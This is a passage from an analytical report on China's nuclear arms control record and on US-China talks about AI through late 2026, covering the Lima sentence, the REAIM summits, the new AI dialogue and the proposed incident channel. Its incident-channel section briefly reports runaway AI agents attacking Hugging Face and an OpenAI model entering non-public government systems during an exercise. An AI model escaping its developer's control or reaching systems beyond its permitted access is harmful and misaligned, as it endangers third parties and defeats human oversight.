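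China has also proposed agreements of its own. It offered the other four powers a no-first-use treaty in 1994 and revived the idea in February 2024. In July 2024, the same month it suspended talks with the United States, it submitted a paper to a Non-Proliferation Treaty meeting in Geneva suggesting either a treaty or a joint political statement on no first use.

China would give up little under these proposals, because it already has such a policy. But the proposals are hard to reconcile with deep mistrust. Nobody can verify a promise about what a president would do in a war, so a government that expected Washington to cheat would have little use for one. China may want the promise for its political effect on American alliances, or it may expect Washington to keep refusing. The proposals show that China is willing to discuss nuclear commitments while relations are bad and the arsenals are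 unequal, at least when it chooses the subject.

### Unofficial talks

Chinese experts have discussed nuclear weapons with Americans much more often than Chinese diplomats have. Diplomats call such meetings Track 2 if only experts and former officials attend, and Track 1.5 if serving officials also come in a private capacity. The longest Track 1.5 series was one the Pentagon funded until 2019.

The most recent meeting took place in Beijing on 9 and 10 November 2026, ten days before the Shenzhen summit. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) describes it as the third in a series. Christine Wormuth, the organisation's president, led the American group. The Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank, and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network were partners in the meeting. The Chinese participants included former officials,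 and everyone attended in a personal capacity.

The participants worked on principles for fail-safe reviews, in which a country regularly examines its own nuclear weapons systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. They also discussed how to encourage governments to carry out these reviews. Such reviews avoid most of China's usual objections. Each country inspects itself, so China would not have to reveal where its missiles are or accept a limit on them. A small arsenal also needs protection from accidents as much as a large one does. However, a review done in secret gives other countries little reassurance.

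Unofficial talks are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept, because it can disown anything said in them. But they show that Chinese institutions will discuss nuclear dangers with Americans even though the United States has not acknowledged mutual vulnerability or cut its arsenal.

### The alleged test and the quiet talks of 2026

In February 2026, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The alleged explosion was equivalent to 10 tons of TNT, less than a thousandth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. China denied the accusation. *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026) reports that the international organisation that monitors the test ban had detected two very small seismic events on 22 June 2020 but could not determine their cause.

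The public evidence is inconclusive. Monitoring stations can detect faint tremors, but at this size an explosion is hard to tell from a minor earthquake or some other event.

American and Chinese officials discussed the accusation privately during the year. Williams, citing the Wall Street Journal, says they met on the sidelines of multilateral meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reports that American officials told the Journal the talks also covered China's growing arsenal. China had therefore resumed some official contact on nuclear weapons without announcing an end to the 2024 suspension. Meeting on the sidelines of other events probably made this easier.

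France, which chairs the regular meetings of the five nuclear powers, was meanwhile trying to widen their agenda. On 27 April its foreign minister said that France would urge the five to discuss strategic risks, ending the production of fissile material for weapons, the test ban and, eventually, strategic stability. On 1 May France, Britain and the United States proposed talks among the five on better ways to detect nuclear tests of any size.

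Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. Their governments agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The Chinese statement was a page long and gave few details. Even so, the agreement is some evidence against the seat-belt argument, because it covers the kind of crisis tool that Chinese leaders supposedly think encourages American patrols.

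Officials from the five powers met in New York in the week of 5 October. None of the governments publicly described the discussions. The Arms Control Association learned of the meeting from diplomats who did not want to be named.

That same week, American and Chinese accounts of the private contacts diverged. On 6 October, CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), a CNN source said that China had raised the idea first and that the two sides had discussed visits to American national laboratories and similar Chinese facilities. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), also citing CNN, added that the officials had discussed test sites too, and that the contacts were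 informal and fairly low-level.

Three days later a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether it could confirm the discussions and whether China was open to such visits. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied, "The relevant report is not true" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 9, 2026*, 2026). The same day, senior Chinese officials gave the Arms Control Association a narrower denial, saying that China had not proposed reciprocal visits.

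These denials have several possible explanations. CNN's source may have been wrong. The Americans may have raised the idea and the Chinese may have listened. Or a Chinese official may have suggested it informally, and the ministry disowned it once it became public. China let American scientists into its laboratories in the 1980s and 1990s, but more recently it has preferred to show foreigners less sensitive sites. Guancha reports that in March 2026 China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing.

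Visits and instruments at the test sites would help if the worry is that monitoring cannot detect very small tests, but the Americans made them harder for China to accept. On 8 October Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, repeated the accusation about the 2020 test at a public event at the United Nations. The American mission had advertised the event by calling the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Several diplomatic observers found Yeaw's presentation confrontational. A Chinese official who agreed to the visits and instruments that week would have seemed to be answering a charge rather than joining an equal exchange.

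China's ambassador for disarmament, Li Chijiang, said at the UN on 16 October that countries must honour the moratorium on testing and that "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" must make drastic cuts, as reported in Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). Li was clearly talking about the United States, although by SIPRI's count Russia has the largest arsenal. His wording exempted Russia from a duty that the government, in its 2025 white paper, had assigned to the countries with the largest arsenals.

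### What the three presidents signed in Shenzhen

The three presidents met for 80 minutes on 19 November. Nuclear weapons were on the agenda apparently because Trump insisted (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). Three days earlier, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had described the purpose more broadly, saying that the leaders would discuss world peace and "strategic stability in major-country relations" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, 2026).

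The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four numbered points. The nuclear point has two sentences. In one, the presidents repeat the Reagan-Gorbachev line, and in the other they promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The other three points are about reforming the United Nations, producing more fuel and restraining the International Criminal Court.

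The declaration sets no date for the dialogue and does not name the officials who will conduct it. It does not mention limits, missile defence, testing, launch notices or no first use. In some ways it is weaker than the statement the same three countries made with France and Britain in January 2022. That statement also named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

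In a statement released before the meeting, Xi called nuclear weapons a "Sword of Damocles" and said that countries should eventually destroy them all. The Arms Control Association noted that he did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first.

China probably still held to the condition when Xi left it out, since Li Chijiang had repeated a version of it only a month earlier. Xi was hosting both presidents, and the usual wording would have applied to Putin as well as Trump. Xi also had no need to state the condition, because China has always attached it to negotiations on cuts, and the three presidents promised only a dialogue in their declaration. Still, Chinese diplomats had objected on principle to three-way talks with Russia and the United States in 2020, and in 2026 China hosted the first summit of the three countries and agreed to a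 three-way dialogue on nuclear risks.

Russia has expressed the clearest doubts since the summit. On 20 November the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) quoted Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, as saying there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or among the three countries. He did say the summit might bring detailed discussion closer. Five days later Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would continue working on the issues from Shenzhen and might return to nuclear risks, according to the Russian news site Life.ru (2026). Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, also promised working-level coordination.

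None of them gave a date. A three-way format lets any one country delay the talks, so Russian reluctance could spare China from deciding how much it is willing to discuss. If the dialogue never starts, we will not learn whether China meant to take part seriously.

### Fifteen answers compared

The table compares China's responses to fifteen proposals and agreements. Two of the measures China refused would have been easy to join. The first is the halt to fissile material production that the other four recognised nuclear powers announced in the 1990s. China is thought to have stopped production too, but it has never promised not to restart. The second is the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002 under which countries announce missile launches and publish yearly statements about their missile programmes.

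"Equal in form" means the same rules apply to everyone, even if the effects differ. The last column is a rough judgement about China's relations with the United States or, for the 2009 agreement, with Russia.

| Measure | China's answer | Parties | Binding or declaratory | Intrusive | Equal in form | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Refused | Multilateral | Binding | No | Yes | Hostile |
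| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1992 | Accepted | Multilateral | Binding | Not for China | No, favours China | Poor |
| Halt to fissile material production, 1990s onward | Refused | Multilateral | Declaratory | No | Yes | Varied |
| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Signed | Multilateral | Binding | Yes, on paper | Yes | Poor |
| Non-targeting pledge, 1998 | Accepted | Bilateral | Declaratory | No | Yes | Good |
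| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Refused | Multilateral | Declaratory | Slightly | Yes | Fair |
| Launch notices with Russia, 2009 | Accepted | Bilateral | Binding | Slightly | Yes | Good |
| Three-power arms control, 2020 | Refused | Three powers | Binding | Probably | Not settled | Poor |
| Statement on nuclear war, January 2022 | Accepted | Multilateral | Declaratory | No | Yes | Poor |
| American risk-reduction proposals, early 2024 | No substantive answer | Bilateral | Not settled | Slightly | Yes | Fair |
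| Second round of arms control talks, 2024 | Suspended | Bilateral | Neither, a dialogue | No | Yes | Fair |
| Notice of a missile test, September 2024 | Given | China alone | Voluntary | No | No, only China gave it | Fair |
| Military crisis memorandum, September 2026 | Agreed to sign | Bilateral | Not published | Probably not | Not published | Good |
| Reciprocal site visits, 2026 | Denied discussing | Bilateral | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Good |
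| Shenzhen declaration, November 2026 | Accepted | Three powers | Declaratory | No | Yes | Good |

None of these features distinguishes what China accepted from what it refused. China accepted three of the six multilateral measures and refused three. It has signed binding treaties and turned down voluntary pledges. Nearly every measure in the table had formally equal terms, including most of those China refused. Good relations help, but China also accepted three measures when relations were poor. Intrusiveness comes closest, since the only intrusive measure China accepted was the test ban, whose inspections have never begun.

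Whether a measure would have made China give up something its arsenal was about to need, or might need later, is a better predictor of China's decisions than anything in the columns. Four of the measures would have restricted China's own weapons: the two test bans, the halt to fissile material production and the three-power talks. China accepted only one of them. It refused the 1963 treaty while preparing its first test, and it turned down the 2020 talks about three months after it began building the silo fields. By refusing to promise a halt to fissile material production, it kept the right to make the material that a much larger arsenal would need.

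Fifteen cases are too few to prove much, and a different selection might look different. They are still enough to show where each of the five reasons works and where it fails:

| Reason | What it explains | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual vulnerability | Accepting a limit in 1996, while a treaty restrained American interceptors, and none since that treaty ended | Refusing to promise a halt to fissile material production in the 1990s, under the same treaty |
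| Unequal arsenals | Refusing the three-power talks in 2020 | Signing the test ban; giving launch notices to Russia but not regularly to the United States |
| Secrecy | Denying the site visits; staying out of the Hague Code; bargaining over test ban inspections | Not answering the 2024 proposal for a crisis hotline |
| Mistrust of the United States | Treating Russia and the United States differently on launch notices | Accepting a non-targeting pledge that nobody could check; proposing a no-first-use treaty |
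| Political relations first | The 1998 pledge and the agreements of late 2026 | Signing the test ban months after a crisis over Taiwan; joining the 2022 statement |

The events of 2024 are especially hard to explain as responses to the political climate. Within a few months, China left the American proposals unanswered, suspended arms control talks in protest over Taiwan, and then gave Washington notice of a missile test. Relations did not change enough in that time to explain all three. China seems to have avoided commitments to the United States but remained willing to act when it saw a reason to.

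Late 2026 fits the political argument better, though relations were not entirely smooth. A week before the summit, a BBC reporter asked whether a spying scandal involving the chip company Nvidia would damage relations. Mao Ning told the Americans to stop inventing stories about Chinese spies, then said that China was ready to build a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026* (2026). The arms package for Taiwan had not been approved, which may also have helped. But even with good relations, the United States got only a dialogue and a promised memorandum, with no limit on weapons.

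### Does China move when others adopt its ideas?

Gallagher argues that China agreed to arms control when its leaders believed that other nuclear powers were moving towards its ideas, such as keeping nuclear weapons only for retaliation, and not because it had caught up militarily or learned to think like the Americans.

The years before 1996 fit this well. The United States and the Soviet Union issued a joint statement on nuclear war in 1985 and signed a missile treaty in 1987. In 1991 they agreed on deep cuts in long-range weapons and began withdrawing most of their short-range ones from abroad. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year. By 1996, Gallagher writes, the two largest powers had "essentially met" the conditions China set in 1982, so China decided it should take a major step too.

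"Essentially" overstates the case, since neither power had stopped improving its weapons and the United States still refused to promise no first use. China also had other motives. Washington had made joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition for fully carrying out a civilian nuclear agreement, and non-nuclear countries strongly disliked China's continued testing. But these motives do not fully explain why China made so many concessions so quickly in 1996. Johnston had expected self-interest to lead China to delay, and Gallagher's explanation better fits what happened.

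Gallagher's theory fits later events less well. Obama's call for a world without nuclear weapons should have looked like movement towards China's ideas, but China's leaders decided on a larger arsenal before Obama left office. Gallagher could reply that the change mattered only if Chinese leaders believed in it, and by then they had seen the Senate reject the test ban and Bush abandon the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because we mostly infer what Chinese leaders believed from what they did.

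The agreement in Shenzhen is also hard to explain this way. In the previous two years the United States had begun building Golden Dome, planned more options for limited nuclear war and let New START expire. In October Li Chijiang told the UN that some countries should give up policies based on winning a nuclear war. China evidently did not think American nuclear policy was becoming more like its own, but a month later it agreed to a dialogue.

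Perhaps Gallagher's explanation applies only to steps that require China to give up something significant. A dialogue with no date or agenda requires so little that China's agreement to it hardly needs a special explanation. Trump may also have adopted a Chinese idea, though not one about weapons. By endorsing "strategic stability" in the broad sense, he may have accepted China's view that the political relationship comes first.

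Gallagher's account of the 1990s suggests how the two sides may misread the Shenzhen declaration. Americans then expected trust to grow out of practical cooperation on specific problems, but the Chinese wanted to agree on intentions and general principles first and work on specifics later. A Chinese official could therefore regard the declaration as real progress, while an American official who wants launch notices or talks on missile numbers would see almost nothing in it.

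The test ban remains the best evidence that China will accept a limit that requires sacrifice when its leaders think the other nuclear powers are changing too. The United States now accuses China of breaking the ban. If the accusation is true, China refrained from testing for 24 years and resumed when its leaders thought American policy was moving away from their ideas. That would be consistent with Gallagher's explanation, but it would also give American officials a strong reason to demand inspections before accepting another Chinese promise.

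## The US-China talks on AI since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on artificial intelligence in May 2024, two months before China suspended the nuclear arms control talks. The next official round came 28 months later, in September 2026. The table sorts the main official steps into dialogues, declarations (statements of principle) and commitments (promises to do something specific).

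| Date | Step | Kind | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | China and the United States endorse a call for responsible military AI in The Hague | Declaration | No |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Dialogue | Nothing to check |
| September 2024 | The United States endorses a longer text in Seoul and China does not | Declaration | No |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use in Lima | Declaration | No |
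| February 2026 | Neither country endorses a third text in A Coruña | Declaration | No |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to launch an AI dialogue | Commitment to talk | Yes, officials met in September |
| 20 September 2026 | Officials discuss AI during trade talks in New York | Dialogue | Nothing to check |
| 26 September 2026 | Both governments announce a dialogue and an incident channel | Commitment | Partly |
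| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on human involvement in military decisions, by the American account | Unwritten understanding | No |

### Geneva, May 2024

At their meeting in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Press reports beforehand had suggested they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, but they agreed only to a meeting of officials, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

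Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Both were technology security officials. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, was instead a diplomat responsible for overall relations with the United States as head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

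The two governments described the meeting differently. The White House said that the two sides had discussed AI safety and risk management, and that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. American officials had said before the meeting that they would not negotiate over their export controls, which were the grievance China most wanted to discuss.

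In Geneva, the two sides promised only to keep communicating. They discussed a second round when Jake Sullivan visited Beijing that August but never held it, and neither has publicly explained why. One likely reason is their differences over chip export controls, which the Biden administration tightened again in December. Another is that Biden had only five months left in office. China had announced a suspension of the nuclear talks, but it did not announce one for the AI talks.

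The two countries cooperated better at the United Nations that year. The United States sponsored a General Assembly resolution on safe AI in March, and China sponsored one in July on helping poorer countries develop the technology. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and neither resolution covered military uses.

### The sentence agreed in Lima

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. They also said that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

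China had not made such a statement before. The United States, Britain and France had each made a similar one by 2022, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. China did so six months later, jointly with the United States, while the arms control talks were still suspended.

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it is narrower than the similar American policy. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose software combined satellite and radar data, detected an apparent attack, chose targets and recommended a launch, and a leader with a few minutes to decide approved it. This would satisfy the Lima sentence. Whether it met the American standard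 would depend on how much people had checked the data and the recommendation.

The difference matters more as China moves towards launch on warning, because a leader who must decide before the warheads land has less time to question the computers' output. Inspectors could verify that a launch needs a human order, but they would struggle to verify how much the person giving it relied on a machine, and neither government offered inspections anyway. The Lima statement is best read as a declaration that requires little of either country, since neither is known to want a computer to start a nuclear war. Its value is that a Chinese or American officer who proposed such a system would now have to contradict the president's published position.

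### China at the military AI summits

The main international meetings on military AI are the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a short "call to action" for governments to use military AI responsibly and in line with international law. It set no rules and provided no way to check compliance.

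At the same summit, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on military AI, with more specific principles on testing, training and the ability to switch systems off. More than 50 countries have joined it, but China has not.

At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" with more detail on human control and risk assessment. China attended but did not endorse it, and its foreign ministry said only that China would keep working constructively with others. Xi agreed to the Lima sentence two months later, so China was willing to say something about military AI. It may dislike texts drafted by American allies, or it may have found the longer Seoul text too specific.

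Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text. China and the United States, the two largest military powers in AI, both declined, although the United States had endorsed the Seoul text. None of the three texts was binding, so China avoided only political embarrassment by declining the last two.

China's position on autonomous weapons helps explain how it can support human control so readily. It has told a UN forum in Geneva that countries should ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that are lethal, work without human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be switched off, kill indiscriminately and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features, so such a ban would restrict almost nothing that China or anyone else is building.

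### What experts have worked out unofficially

Experts from the two countries began discussing military AI well before their governments did. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In 2020 the dialogue's leaders, retired American general John Allen and former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, published companion essays on its early work. Participants had discussed whether to put some targets off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how to keep people responsible for what those weapons do.

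The two institutes have also worked on a shared glossary. This matters because China's definition of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon excludes any weapon that an operator can switch off, while many Western campaigners would ban such weapons. If negotiators agreed to ban "autonomous weapons" before defining the term, each government could sign without changing what it does.

Scientists have met separately to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models. In Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without permission, helping to design weapons of mass destruction or carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own. These overlap with the risks that the governments took up in 2026.

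The unofficial talks have produced vocabulary, proposals and personal contacts, but neither government has adopted any of their documents. The Lima sentence resembles ideas that experts had discussed for years and may reflect their influence, though American officials had their own reasons to ask for it. The unofficial talks are continuing. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported a discussion at Brookings in October about how to make the new official dialogue useful. The fail-safe meeting in Beijing the next month addressed the related problem of accidents in nuclear systems.

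### From Beijing to New York

The Trump administration discussed AI with China at the Beijing summit in May 2026. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, the presidents had "constructive exchanges" on the subject and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue.

The American description was more specific. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent also said that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. This American reading of Chinese motives is not obviously right, since a country that is behind might fear that guardrails would keep it there.

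The first meeting took four months to arrange. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials planned to meet before Xi's visit to Washington but had not set the dates. The two sides met in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one with the trade representative, Jamieson Greer.

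Chinese official accounts of the New York meeting give very little detail. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in the headline but gives it one sentence in the text, after several lines on trade. Four days later, a commerce ministry spokesman called the talks the "first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks were the first only under that mechanism, because the Geneva meeting had taken place earlier.

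Bessent told CNBC that he and He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He hoped they would begin discussing protocols on the main risks, and named runaway AI agents and non-state actors. He had said in May that the countries would set up a protocol, but four months later they had apparently not begun negotiating one.

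### "Super Intelligence" and "AI"

Both governments announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. The White House released the American text late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the main passage. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), followed within hours.

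| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Change of name | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

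The two texts agree on substance more closely than the accounts of Geneva did. Both describe the same two steps, and neither contains a complaint about the other country. The visible difference is the term for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", and the White House said that Xi had agreed to use it, but Chinese officials kept saying "AI". Most specialists use "superintelligence" for a future system that far exceeds human abilities. If an American official took the term in that sense, the channel would cover very little today. Bessent evidently uses it for current models too, so the two governments probably mean the same thing, but an agreement about what to report would need to define the term.

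American officials also set limits on the dialogue straight away. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Since Geneva, China had argued that the United Nations should have the main role in governing AI. The two governments can avoid arguing over the UN's role if they only exchange views in a bilateral dialogue.

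The September announcement includes a promise to set up a channel, which can be checked by seeing whether the channel exists. The earlier steps, such as exchanges of views, included no promise to build anything.

### Did the November round take place?

Bessent raised expectations for the Shenzhen summit in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the summit would advance the dialogue and that the American side expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Testing before release is the most practical item either government has mentioned, because companies in both countries already do it and could compare methods without revealing how their models work.

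Chinese coverage of the same speech varied. Shi and Liu (2026), in the Xinhua report *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, omitted the practical items and said only that the countries were "currently establishing" a dialogue to guard against shared risks and misunderstandings. The broadcaster Phoenix TV included the items in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (ifeng, 2026), which said that Bessent hoped to set up a channel for reporting risks and to exchange standards for testing large models. China Daily backed the dialogue in an editorial on 12 November, but said that the United States was contradicting itself by asking for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Yang Tao had made a similar complaint in Geneva.

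The governments had not announced a date for the round by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Trump and Xi met two days later. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's proposal, not as an agreement, and does not mention military AI, the incident channel or a meeting of the dialogue. On 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next round as scheduled for that month.

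There is no public evidence that officials held a separate AI round in November. They may have held one without announcing it, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as that round, which would loosely meet the White House's deadline. In either case, Bessent is the obvious candidate to lead the American side, since he travelled to Shenzhen and spoke about AI afterwards. Neither government has named a head for its side of the dialogue.

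### What Bessent said about military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was the most ambitious claim about AI from the summit. Bessent called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip.

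No written statement from either government records this agreement, and the three-power declaration on nuclear weapons signed that day does not mention AI. By contrast, both governments had published the same point in Lima. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is about AI in general.

Bessent also described the agreement in three different ways in one interview:

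- Humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not act on its own in major military actions.
- Neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

The first version would be radical because requiring a human to take part in every decision would force both navies to change how they defend their ships. Ships carry defensive guns that automatically detect and shoot down incoming missiles, because a person would be too slow. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for such systems. The third version would change almost nothing, since no government is likely to let software start a major operation. The effect of the second would lie in between, depending on what counts as a major action, such as whether a swarm of drones choosing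 its own targets would be one.

It is also unclear whether "involved" means that a person approves each attack, watches and can stop it, or only gave the original order. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Nobody could check compliance in any case, because a drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other.

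Until China confirms the understanding Bessent described, the Lima sentence remains the only limit on military AI that both governments have jointly put in writing. Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, and an unwritten understanding between presidents can have some value.

### Does the incident channel work yet?

On 10 November Bessent said that the United States and China had agreed to establish a direct channel, but neither government has since announced that it is open. EconoTimes noted that they had not said who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. Ben Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, made the same point in September about what counts as a reportable incident.

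The United States had proposed a channel for incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan. Two events from 2026 show why such a threshold is hard to apply. In one, runaway AI agents carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the attack and said that laboratories must answer for what their agents do. In the other, in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records.

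Neither incident is known to have harmed anyone in China, so the United States had nothing to report if only damage to the other country counts. Both incidents probably qualify if a report is due whenever a model escapes its developer's control, since the next target could be Chinese. This wider definition would produce more useful warnings, but each government would have to tell its main rival about the failures of its best models, which would also reveal what those models can do.

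Washington and Moscow solved a similar problem in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other immediately of specific events: any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war, and unidentified objects on their missile warning systems. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* is cited by EconoTimes, also looks to Cold War crisis contacts as a model. He argues that without shared criteria for when to notify and how to respond, one country could mistake a technical failure in the other for an attack.

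If an American company's agent escaped and shut down part of a Chinese power grid, an American official might call Beijing to say it was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing, so the call alone would prove little. It would be more convincing if it came before the Chinese had traced the intrusion and included details that helped them stop it. A channel for such calls therefore needs technical staff on both ends who can share these details quickly, and an advance agreement about what they may reveal. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder them.

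Outsiders could partly check whether the governments keep their promise, because the governments could announce a successful test call. It would be much harder to tell whether either government had concealed an incident, although companies and victims sometimes disclose incidents, as OpenAI did.

### Why the finance officials are in charge

National security and foreign ministry officials led the 2024 talks. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice-premier for economic affairs, took over. The simplest explanation is that the two already had a working relationship from more than a year of tariff negotiations, and each reports directly to his president. A vice-premier also has far more authority than the foreign ministry department head who led China's side in Geneva in 2024, so judging by rank at least, China now takes the talks more seriously.

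Economic officials can discuss some of the dangers of AI without going into either country's war plans. Private companies build the most advanced models, and cyberattacks by criminals or runaway AI agents threaten banks and businesses in both countries. China's commerce ministry can also describe the meetings as part of the trade talks, which is much less delicate than announcing security talks with the United States.

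But Bessent and He have no authority over either country's military. The Central Military Commission, under Xi, decides how the Chinese military uses AI, and the Pentagon decides for the American military. The agreement about human involvement will change nothing unless someone turns it into orders for those two institutions, and no defence official from either country has publicly taken on that job. The memorandum on military crises, which the governments agreed to sign in September, would be a natural place for the agreement, but ABC News describes the memorandum and the AI channel as separate projects. A commander who feared that an AI-guided drone had gone astray might not know which one to use.

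Including AI in the trade talks also exposes it to trade disputes. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent defended the restrictions in the same interview where he announced the agreement on military decisions. He also said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Bessent thus wants Chinese negotiators' help with AI safety while defending the export controls they object to most.

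That connection sometimes helps, because each side has something to lose by walking out. In September the presidents extended their tariff truce by two months, from 10 November to about 10 January 2027. They are due to discuss it again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

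## Do the same reasons apply to AI?

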